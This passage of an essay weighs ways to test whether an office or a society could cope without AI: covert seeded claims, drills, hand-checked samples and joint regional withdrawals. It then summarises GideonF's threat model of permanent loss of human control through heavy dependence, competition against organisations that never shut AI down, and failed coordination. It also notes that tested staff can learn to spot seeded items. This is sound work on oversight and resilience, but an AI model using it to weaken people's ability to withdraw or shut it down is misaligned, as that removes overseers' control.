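If the test has consequences, officers might learn what seeded claims look like and check the rest less carefully. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its test images each year, but officers at another airport judged about a third of the images unrealistic. The best check is a second, covert test. The first airport sent people through security with hidden knives, and the office could similarly submit claims from invented people through the ordinary channel. If officers catch 80% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the errors in these claims, they have learned to recognize the seeded claims.

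Some training for the test is welcome. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and airports insert fictional threats partly to keep officers alert. Testing an office may therefore help it catch more real errors. But its score then measures how well it does while being tested, and it could do worse if the tests stopped.

Drills have a more obvious drawback. In year 5, a one-week drill at 35% of normal volume loses 65% of a week's work, or about 1.25% of the year's. In year 0 it would have lost only 0.2%. The loss grows as the office becomes more dependent on AI, so managers will be most tempted to skip the drill when they most need the result. The yearly figure also doesn't show that all the delay falls on people who happened to apply that week. In a hospital, staff could miss disease during a drill.

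Officers could decide a small random sample of claims by hand throughout the year while the system handles the same claims as usual, so that nobody waits longer. This keeps officers in practice and produces a steady record of their accuracy. It wouldn't show whether the ministry still accepts the old data format or whether the office has enough desks for extra staff. Only a full withdrawal of the system tests those things, and a week-long withdrawal, like a short outage, can make an office look better prepared than it is. Banning overtime and checking the accuracy of the decisions afterwards would make the test more reliable, but the office still wouldn't know how its staff would cope with a year without the system.

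### Options only a whole society can use

A country could have thousands of offices that each pass their own drills and still be unable to do without AI, for instance because they count on the same retired officers. A joint drill, in which every office in a region stops using AI at once, would expose this. Asking people what they would pay for everyone to stop using AI, as economists did with TikTok, could show whether people use AI mainly to keep up with one another.

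Neither method covers the largest cases. GideonF supposes that developers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked, even if not every system in use is built that way. He then considers how people could still lose control permanently. Society might depend on the systems so heavily that shutting them down would be a catastrophe, with no backup able to replace them. Organisations that ever used their power to shut AI down might lose out to those that never did. Or everyone might be willing to stop together but fail to coordinate. Any of these could happen even if every off switch worked and everyone entitled to press one had passed a test of how to do it.

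GideonF accepts that a world of automated organisations could last indefinitely without counting as permanent disempowerment, as long as people could still coordinate to shut the systems down. Whether humans had permanently lost control would then depend on an ability to coordinate that nobody had used. Governments could rehearse parts of that coordination, such as how quickly several ministries can agree on a joint withdrawal. No government can withdraw AI from an entire economy for a week as a test, and even if one did, its rivals would still be using AI.
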